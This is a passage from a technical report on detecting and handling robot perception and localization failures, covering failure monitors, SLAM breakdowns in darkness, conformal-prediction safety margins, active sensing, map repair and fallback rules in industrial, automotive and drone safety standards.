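| Share of time with a faulty estimate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (as in the test) | 45 min | 17 min | 72% |
| 1% | 5.5 min | 19 min | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.55 min | 19 min | 3% |

If perception fails 0.1% of the time, 97% of the monitor's alarm time is false. Reducing that to 50% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.055%, 34 times lower than the current rate.

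Recall here is the share of faulty time that the monitor flags, not the share of failures. A recall of 50% could mean that the monitor flags only the second half of every failure, so its warnings come late, or that it flags half of the failures from start to finish and misses the rest. The published figures do not distinguish between these cases.

### Conditions the monitor has not seen

Much recent research on learned monitors concerns vision-language-action models and similar robot policies. For example, *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of a proposed action. According to *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), most such monitors stay fixed after deployment. That paper's monitor instead keeps refitting its last layer while the robot works.

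Monitors are sometimes less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests a detector that flags inputs unlike its training data. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on failures and on successes, and guessing would give 50%. On a real robot's kitchen tasks, the detector scored 77.9% for familiar tasks and 63.0% for unfamiliar ones. On tasks with cubes, it scored 68.3% and 68.1%.

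*Streaming Failure Forecasting* points out that unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to failure. A robot that has never seen a red wall may still measure the distance to it correctly. A detector of unusual inputs would raise a false alarm at the wall, but could miss a failure in a familiar corridor with identical doors.

A learned monitor can also learn the wrong signal. If every failure in its training data happened in dim light, it can score well by detecting dim light and still miss failures caused by glare. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore argues that researchers need to test monitors on types of disturbance left out of training. It also warns that the guarantees of conformal prediction, which sets margins from past errors, do not automatically hold when conditions change.

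Monitors also need testing under ordinary conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* describes a probe on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, that could identify in hindsight the steps before a failure but also raised many warnings in clean runs.

Elapsed time can inflate a monitor's score. If successful runs end within 20 seconds and failed ones continue for a minute, an alarm that always sounds after 25 seconds catches every failure without using a camera. *EgoOddball* (2026) checks monitors for this effect by comparing runs over a common observation window. A robot can legitimately use elapsed time to predict failure, but a high score based on it doesn't show that the monitor can recognize a perception error.

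### When the monitor fails with the system

A second monitor helps most if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two monitors each have a recall of 55% and a false alarm rate of 1.9%, and perception fails 0.1% of the time. If their errors are independent, reacting only when both raise an alarm would increase precision from 3% to 46%, but recall would fall to 30%. Reacting when either raises an alarm would cut the share of missed failures from 45% to 20%. If both monitors always make the same errors, neither rule improves on a single monitor.

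The same question applies to a monitor and the perception software it checks, especially if both are neural networks that receive the same image. Rabiee and Biswas argue that the monitor has an easier task. For example, it only has to recognize that an image is too dark for depth estimation, without estimating the depth itself.

The internal check in MASt3R-SLAM, a mapping system built on the MASt3R network, failed in the dark. The network predicts 3D geometry for two images, and the system accepts a match between pixels if the two predictions agree to within 10 cm. *Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026) reports that about 93% of pixels passed this test on one dark recording. Across five dark recordings, 97% to 100% of the accepted matches were wrong by more than 5 pixels, about the same as for random matches. Predictions for two images of pure noise agreed about as often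 (93.6%) as those for two real dark images (93.5%).

The false agreement also disrupted the mapping. MASt3R-SLAM stores a new reference image, called a keyframe, when the share of confident matches falls below a third. Because that share stayed high, the system stored only 7 keyframes from 1,605 images. It still ran at normal speed and reported no errors.

Rajule and colleagues used this weakness to detect failures by treating unusually high agreement as a warning sign. On 66 labelled runs, the ROC-AUC was 95%, and an alarm threshold of 65% agreement caught 9 of the 11 failures with no false alarms. However, they chose the threshold using these same runs. When they tried it with a different camera on a walking robot, a healthy run had 72% agreement and would have triggered a false alarm.

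The failure also left less evidence for detecting it. The useful readings come from pairs of keyframes, and the failing runs had very few pairs. In three of those runs, the first reading came after 5.6 to 10.5 seconds, by which time a robot moving at 1 metre per second would have travelled up to 10.5 m.

In *Noctif3R*, Chauhan, Abhang and colleagues (2026) tested several SLAM systems on nine very dark image sequences. DROID-SLAM returned a complete route for every sequence, but none of the routes contained useful information about the camera's movement. A monitor meant to predict such failures had a ROC-AUC of 50%, the same as guessing. A simple measure of light did better with at most a sixtieth of the computation. This supports Rabiee and Biswas's argument that darkness is easy to recognize, but a more complex monitor can still miss it.

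Checking whether a route looks plausible did not help either. In one recording, a robot walked through a warehouse and back, so an accurate route should end near its starting point. Although 86.5% of the images were completely black, DROID-SLAM's invented route ended 4% of its length from the start. Its route from a well-lit recording of the same warehouse ended 9.5% of its length from the start, so the invented route scored better on this test.

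Chauhan and colleagues' own system, Noctif3R, outputs no pose when too few matches pass its confidence checks. It returned no false complete routes on the nine dark sequences, but it tracked the camera successfully on only three and stopped early on the other six. Loosening one of the checks raised the share of images with a pose from 28% to 96% but also produced between two and four false complete routes. Even with stricter checks, 4 of 44 runs produced false routes without warning in a different test that used every image instead of every eighth.

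## How can a robot act safely when its belief may be wrong?

A system such as Noctif3R can withhold a doubtful pose, but a robot that is already moving still needs a next command. Monitors also miss failures, so some wrong estimates reach the planner without a warning. A robot can allow for these undetected errors by keeping a safety margin based on its past errors. When it gets a warning, it can look again, repair its map or change how it moves.

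### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a margin from measured errors instead of from the covariance that the robot reports. Suppose engineers compare the hospital robot's position estimates with an external tracking system and record 99 errors. For a 90% target, they sort the errors and use the 90th smallest as the margin. If that error is 12 cm, the planner keeps the robot 12 cm further from every obstacle. For n recorded errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

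(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The method guarantees a probability of at least 90% that the next error will be no larger than the margin. The guarantee requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) explains that the new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it lies within the margin. The errors can follow any distribution. But if the engineers recorded the old errors on dry floors and the robot later slips on wet ones, the guarantee no longer applies.

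The guarantee also doesn't limit how large the errors outside the margin can be. A margin of 12 cm can meet a 90% target even if one reading in 100 places the robot at the wrong doorway, 3 m away.

### From single frames to whole runs

A 90% guarantee per frame is weak over a whole run. If a robot uses 100 frames and their errors are independent, the chance that every error stays within the margin is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, the error exceeds the margin in ten frames. Real errors are similar in neighbouring frames, so those that exceed the margin tend to come in groups. More runs then stay within the margin throughout, but when an error does exceed it, it can do so for many frames.

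One remedy is to divide the permitted miss rate among the frames. For a 10% miss rate over 100 frames, each frame may miss only 0.1% of the time. *Safe-Ballbot* notes that this makes the margins larger. This approach also needs at least 999 recorded errors, and with exactly 999, the margin equals the largest recorded error.

In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) take the largest estimation error from each of 500 simulated runs and apply conformal prediction to those 500 errors. For a 95% target, the margin is the 476th smallest error. The guarantee applies to all sampled moments of a new run together, even if the errors within a run depend on each other. A separate limit on how fast the error can grow extends the guarantee to the time between samples.

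In Jahanshahi and Chen's simulation, a vehicle passed between circular obstacles during runs of 5 seconds. An hour contains 720 such periods, so a 5% miss rate would allow the error to exceed the margin in 36 of them. Most of these misses would probably not cause a collision, because the vehicle is rarely at the edge of its margin. The method also requires the true state during calibration. Because a new margin changes how the vehicle moves, they repeat the calibration until the margin settles.

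### Guarantees for whole rooms

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, had already applied a similar worst-case score to obstacle detection. Their robot used 3DETR, a neural network that draws a 3D box around each object it detects. They calculated how far the sides of the boxes had to move outwards to enclose every real obstacle. Each calibration room's score was the largest shift needed from any viewpoint, although in practice they checked only a fixed sample of viewpoints.

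The score has to cover all viewpoints because the margin changes the robot's route. A robot that keeps further from chairs sees them from new angles, so errors recorded along the old route may not represent the errors it makes from those angles. A comparison method that averaged over viewpoints gave a margin of 2 cm, while the worst-case score gave 73 cm.

Dixit and colleagues also allowed for an unlucky choice of calibration rooms. The ordinary conformal guarantee holds on average over the sets of rooms they could have collected, so they wanted a 99% chance that the margin from their own set would reach the 85% target. With 400 rooms, this means setting the margin as if the target were about 89%.

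A 73 cm margin on every side would block most gaps between chairs, so the software combines views. The guarantee holds for all viewpoints at once, so once a patch of floor lies outside the enlarged boxes in any one view, the software treats it as free from then on. The blocked area shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

The researchers tested the method on a four-legged robot in a room 8 m square, with four to eight chairs in 30 layouts. The robot avoided collisions in 90% of the layouts with this method and in half of them with the averaging method. With so few layouts, the new method's true success rate could be from about 73% to 98%.

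The guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still, that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms, and that the robot's own state is known. Because of the last assumption, it doesn't cover many of the errors described in this report. If the pose estimate jumped by 40 cm between two views, the second set of boxes would shift by the same distance, and combining the views could mark floor under a chair as free.

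### Later versions, and the missing pose

Several later systems extend this approach. For example, *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly enlarges detected obstacle regions and adds a controller that keeps the robot outside them.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks in which the required distance depends on the object, such as 1 m from a tree and 3 m from a car. Each map cell keeps every label that is plausible given the data, and the planner uses the one that requires the most distance. If no path satisfies these distances, the robot explores to reduce the uncertainty. The guarantee covers the whole task, but it assumes that the robot's pose is known and that any cell in range without a reading is free. A glass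 door that returns no reading violates the second assumption, and the guarantee excludes such sensor failures.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, address rooms that differ from the calibration data by adjusting the threshold as the robot moves. After each step for which feedback arrives, the permitted miss rate αₜ changes to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target, missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one step in ten is a miss. This controls the long-run average, so the robot can still have many misses just after it enters an unfamiliar room.

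In 2,195 simulated searches for objects, the share of runs that ended because the robot came too close to something fell from 25.5% to 9.8%, while the success rate rose only from 11.3% to 13.8%. When the robot kept one large distance from everything, slightly fewer runs ended this way (8.9%), but fewer runs succeeded (8.7%). On a real four-legged robot, the sets of possible labels contained the right one 90.7% of the time, whereas the single most likely label was right 58.1% of the time. The system needs a stronger model or a person to supply correct labels shortly afterwards. Until it has learned an object's label, it may give that object no extra distance.

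None of these systems sets a margin for errors in the robot's own pose. *CoCoNav* (2026), which uses conformal margins around the predicted paths of pedestrians, acknowledges that its calibration ignores noise in perception and state estimation.

*Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that bounds the robot's pose as well as the map. It starts with conformal limits on the error of each measured landmark, then calculates a region that contains every pose and map consistent with those limits. In one simulation, the 99% ellipsoids of a conventional method missed the true pose in 9 of 20 frames, while the new regions contained it in all 20. The conventional method used a simplified model of rotation, so a more accurate conventional method might have missed fewer.

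The regions are not yet practical for a moving robot. Placing new landmarks in the map took 9.3 seconds on average, and refining 20 frames after a loop closure took almost ten minutes. Without loop closures, the regions grew quickly. The test on realistic indoor images also removed false matches using the true camera movement, which is not available to a working robot.

### Checking a language model's answers

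Conformal prediction can also help an agent decide when an answer needs more thought. *CPNav* (2026) applies it to the actions that a vision-language model scores, and *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) to simpler questions that arise when a robot searches for an object.

Suppose the robot is looking for a bed and sees a sofa. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, estimates the probability that a bed is nearby. The software keeps each answer, "yes" or "no", whose probability exceeds a threshold derived from 1,200 pairs of objects with known answers. If exactly one answer remains, the robot uses it. If both or neither remain, the same model reasons step by step before answering. The robot skips this process for common pairs of objects because a larger model has already scored them.

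In 100 simulated runs in HM3D v1, a set of scanned buildings, the robot's success rate was 51.5% with quick answers only and 64.2% with slow reasoning for every question. CovNav reached 62.8% while using slow reasoning for 12.4% of questions, and its estimated average time per answer was 0.72 seconds instead of 3.40.

The conformal guarantee contributes little here. Wu and colleagues set the permitted miss rate to 50%, which tossing a coin would also achieve on a yes-or-no question. Raising it to 80% weakened the guarantee further but sent more questions to slow reasoning (22.4%), probably because the stricter threshold more often rejected both answers. A fixed threshold of 0.5 without conformal prediction reached 60.9%, and 100 runs are too few to confirm a difference of two percentage points.

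The researchers also sorted the failed runs by cause, after excluding anomalous ones.

| Cause of failure | Gibson | HM3D v1 | HM3D v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (missed or misidentified object) | 45.5% | 52.3% | 48.8% |
| Navigation (stuck or unable to reach an area) | 35.2% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| Wrong answer from the language model | 19.3% | 19.2% | 21.2% |

CovNav checks only the language model's answers, not the robot's pose or its distance from obstacles, so even perfect answers would address only about a fifth of the failures. Some failures in that fifth came from quick answers that were wrong but confident enough to pass the check.

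### Looking again when the belief is unreliable

A robot can also decide when it needs new sensor data. *Acting from Belief, Looking When Needed* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents ALONE, a system that lets a drone fly several metres without a new depth image. The drone might use this time to point a shared camera at something else.

ALONE stores its belief as a 50 × 50 grid of positions, each with probabilities for 512 learned patterns of occupied and free space. When the drone moves, the software shifts the belief by the same amount and uses patterns from training to fill in areas the camera has not seen. A new depth image then corrects the result.

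A second network estimates the probability that each small block of the 3D map is right. The drone may make a movement only if this probability is at least 97% for every block it would pass through. It chooses the best movement that qualifies and stops if there is none. It requests a depth image if doubtful blocks have ruled out a clearly better movement and the camera is likely to see them from its current position. It must also request an image after at most five belief updates without one. An update occurs every 3 m or after a 60° turn.

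The table compares ways of deciding when to look, using 100 simulated flights of 50 m per scene. "Lattice" has regularly spaced obstacles, and "Trap" has passages hidden behind other obstacles. Image counts are medians over successful flights.

| When the drone takes a depth image | Success, Lattice | Images, Lattice | Success, Trap | Images, Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALONE | 98% | 7 | 97% | 16 |
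| ALONE's belief, every 2 seconds | 100% | 41 | 100% | 56 |
| ALONE's belief, every 16 seconds | 98% | 6 | 53% | 18 |
| ALONE's belief, whenever uncertain | 100% | 21 | 97% | 32 |
| Ordinary occupancy map, every step | 96% | 981 | 97% | 2,266 |

ALONE reduced the number of images with little loss of success, but taking an image every 2 seconds was at least as safe. A robot that doesn't need its camera for anything else gains little from taking fewer images.

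The experiments also show that overconfidence harms such a system. When Yang and colleagues replaced the belief with another learned model's and kept the same rules for looking, success fell to 59% in Lattice and 75% in Trap. That model requested about as many images as ALONE but was too confident in areas it had predicted wrongly.

ALONE's predictions depend on regular surroundings. Filling in unseen areas improved the overlap between predicted and true obstacles (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.36 in Lattice, but by only 0.09 when the same obstacles stood in random positions. Predictions in a hospital corridor, which is usually regular, could therefore fail when someone leaves a bed there.

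A real drone completed all ten of its 10 m indoor flights, using depth images at 7% of steps. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. A separate tracking camera with inertial sensors measured the drone's movement throughout these flights. The reliability map covers obstacles, so it would not show an error in that tracking.

### Routes that keep the camera tracking

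A planner can reduce the risk of tracking errors by avoiding movements that make images hard to match. Suppose a camera has 640 pixels across an 80° field of view, or 8 pixels per degree, and each exposure lasts 10 milliseconds. Turning at 60° per second then smears each point over about 5 pixels, while turning at 15° per second smears it over about 1. Driving close to a wall also blurs the image. At 1 metre per second, a wall 1 metre to the side crosses the view at up to 57° per second, while one 3 metres away crosses at up to 19°.

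The planner can also count how many mapped features the camera should see at each step. One simple cost for a route is

length + λ Σ max(0, M − Nₖ),

where Nₖ is the expected number of features at step k, M is the number needed for reliable tracking, and λ converts each missing feature into extra metres. Suppose M is 30 and λ is 0.05 m. A 20 m route that passes a bare wall for eight steps, with only 10 features in view, costs 20 + 0.05 × 8 × 20 = 28 m. A 24 m route past door frames and noticeboards has no penalty, so the planner chooses it.

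Drones tilt to accelerate or brake, so a fixed camera tilts with them. Braking at 3 m/s² tilts a drone by about 17°, which can point a forward camera at a blank ceiling. Gentler braking keeps more of the room in view but lengthens the stopping distance.

This kind of planning relies on the same belief it is meant to keep accurate. If the pose estimate is wrong, the features may not be where the planner expects them. A high feature count can also mislead, because identical doors and reflections also produce many features. A planner could give unreliable features less weight, as IV-SLAM does.

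### Repairing the map and finding the pose again

When tracking fails, a robot can relocalize by comparing its current readings with the whole map instead of only the area around its last estimate. If no location matches, it can start a separate map segment and join it to the old map once it recognizes a place in both. Until then, it can use the new segment to avoid nearby obstacles but should not follow routes stored in the old map.

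A particle filter needs extra help, because resampling cannot restore a position that has lost all its particles. Augmented Monte Carlo localization, a standard variant, adds new particles at random positions when readings start to fit the map less well than before. The share of random particles is

max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow),

where w_fast is a recent average of how well the readings fit and w_slow is a longer-term average. If the recent fit drops to 70% of the longer-term value, 30% of the new particles are random. In two identical corridors the fit does not drop, so the method adds none.

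A robot has to find the faulty part of a map before it can repair it. One test uses the regions that Zeng and colleagues calculate. Suppose they place the robot between 19 m and 21 m along a corridor, but a doorway match places it between 22.7 m and 23.3 m. These ranges don't overlap, so the match or one of the earlier limits is wrong, and the software can reject the match. If the earlier region had extended from 16 m to 24 m, the ranges would have overlapped, and the software would have accepted the false match and excluded the true position at 20 m.

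The software can remove a false loop closure from a pose graph by deleting the link and optimizing again. Repairing an occupancy map takes more work because each cell stores only one probability, combined from all its readings. The software has to rebuild the affected area from saved scans and corrected poses. If it has not saved the scans, it can reset the area to unknown, but the planner must then avoid treating unknown cells as free.

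A lost robot can form a new false belief when it relocalizes, because it has little odometry for checking whether a match is only a similar-looking place. Requiring several matches at different places along a short, slow drive reduces this risk, unless all the matches are wrong in the same way.

### Slowing, stopping, switching sensors and calling a person

Slowing down is the mildest response. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.1 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and 0.28 m from half that speed. Moving slowly also gives the sensors more readings per metre and sharper images. But it does not correct the belief, and a robot at half speed will still hit a glass door it cannot detect, though with a quarter of the energy.

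Stopping suits a warehouse robot because its brakes hold it in place without a position estimate. It can then scan again or wait for help. Stopping usually just delays the robot's work, but a robot that stops in a fire exit or on a railway crossing creates a new danger.

A drone cannot stop in this sense, because to hover in place it has to measure its own movement, and that measurement may be what has failed. On Earth, a 1° tilt error like the one in the Ingenuity example would make it drift about 8.6 m in 10 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Landing at once limits the drift but may put the drone down on a road or a person.

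Stopping on a motorway can be dangerous because the traffic behind may not stop. A car braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 9 seconds and 163 m to stop, and it needs usable perception throughout. It is then a stationary obstacle in a fast lane unless it can reach the hard shoulder. Pulling over requires more driving based on a belief that may be wrong, and the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

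A robot can continue by switching to another sensor if that sensor does not share the fault and the software has kept the two sensors' estimates separate. Switching can make the pose estimate jump, which is less dangerous if the robot slows down first.

A person can often answer a question that the software cannot, such as whether something lies under the vehicle, but needs time to do so. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 m in 10 seconds, and the Uber operator in Tempe looked up too late to prevent the collision. Calling a person therefore works best after the robot has stopped.

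### What false alarms cost

The monitor in the earlier example produced 19 minutes of false alarms in every 1,000 minutes of operation. If each alarm lasts 10 seconds, one robot raises a false alarm about every 9 minutes, and a fleet of 20 raises about 2.3 a minute. If a person needs a minute to check each one, the fleet needs more than two people working without a break. When real failures are rare, nearly all the alarms are false, and staff might soon stop checking carefully.

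Slowing to half speed during the same alarms would reduce each robot's travel by only about 1%. A robot can therefore slow down on weak evidence, stop on stronger evidence, and call a person only if a new scan does not resolve the uncertainty. The threshold for each response depends on how bad a collision is compared with that response, as with the 1% limit for stopping described earlier. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, the robot should slow down at a collision probability of about 0.1%. The computed probability should not be the only trigger, because probability dilution lowers it when the robot is lost. A limit on the uncertainty, like aviation's comparison of protection level and alert limit, can trigger a response in that case if the reported uncertainty is not understated.

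On a motorway, a false alarm can cause a crash, since a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second to try to avoid this. Indoors, too many false alarms can trap a robot, so the collision guard for navigation agents limits how often it blocks a command based on depth alone.

### What safety rules require

Fallback rules depend on the machine. For industrial machinery, IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brakes under power and then cuts it, and a category 2 stop halts the machine but leaves the power on. Cutting the power is safe for most wheeled robots on level ground, but the Amazon drones in Oregon fell because their software cut it.

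ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop. Manufacturers usually meet this requirement with a safety-rated laser scanner that triggers the brakes when something enters a set zone in front of the truck. The scanner works independently of the map and the pose estimate, so it still protects people when the estimate is wrong but has high confidence. It does not protect against a downward staircase, and it can miss objects above or below its scanning plane.

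SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation for cars, calls the goal of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, a driver must be ready to take over, while a Level 4 car has to reach that state by itself.

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, sets rules for automated lane keeping on motorways. If the driver does not respond within 10 seconds of a request to take over, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. At 130 km/h, a car that waits the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels more than 500 m before it stops.

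European product rules require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to regain a lost control link or end the flight with less danger to others. A lost link is easier to detect than a wrong position estimate with a small covariance. ArduPilot's failsafe for multi-rotor drones catches some of these position errors. By default, it lands the drone if at least two of the filter's test ratios, which compare innovations with their expected size, stay above 0.8 for a second. A slow error that the filter absorbs keeps those ratios low, so the failsafe does not trigger.
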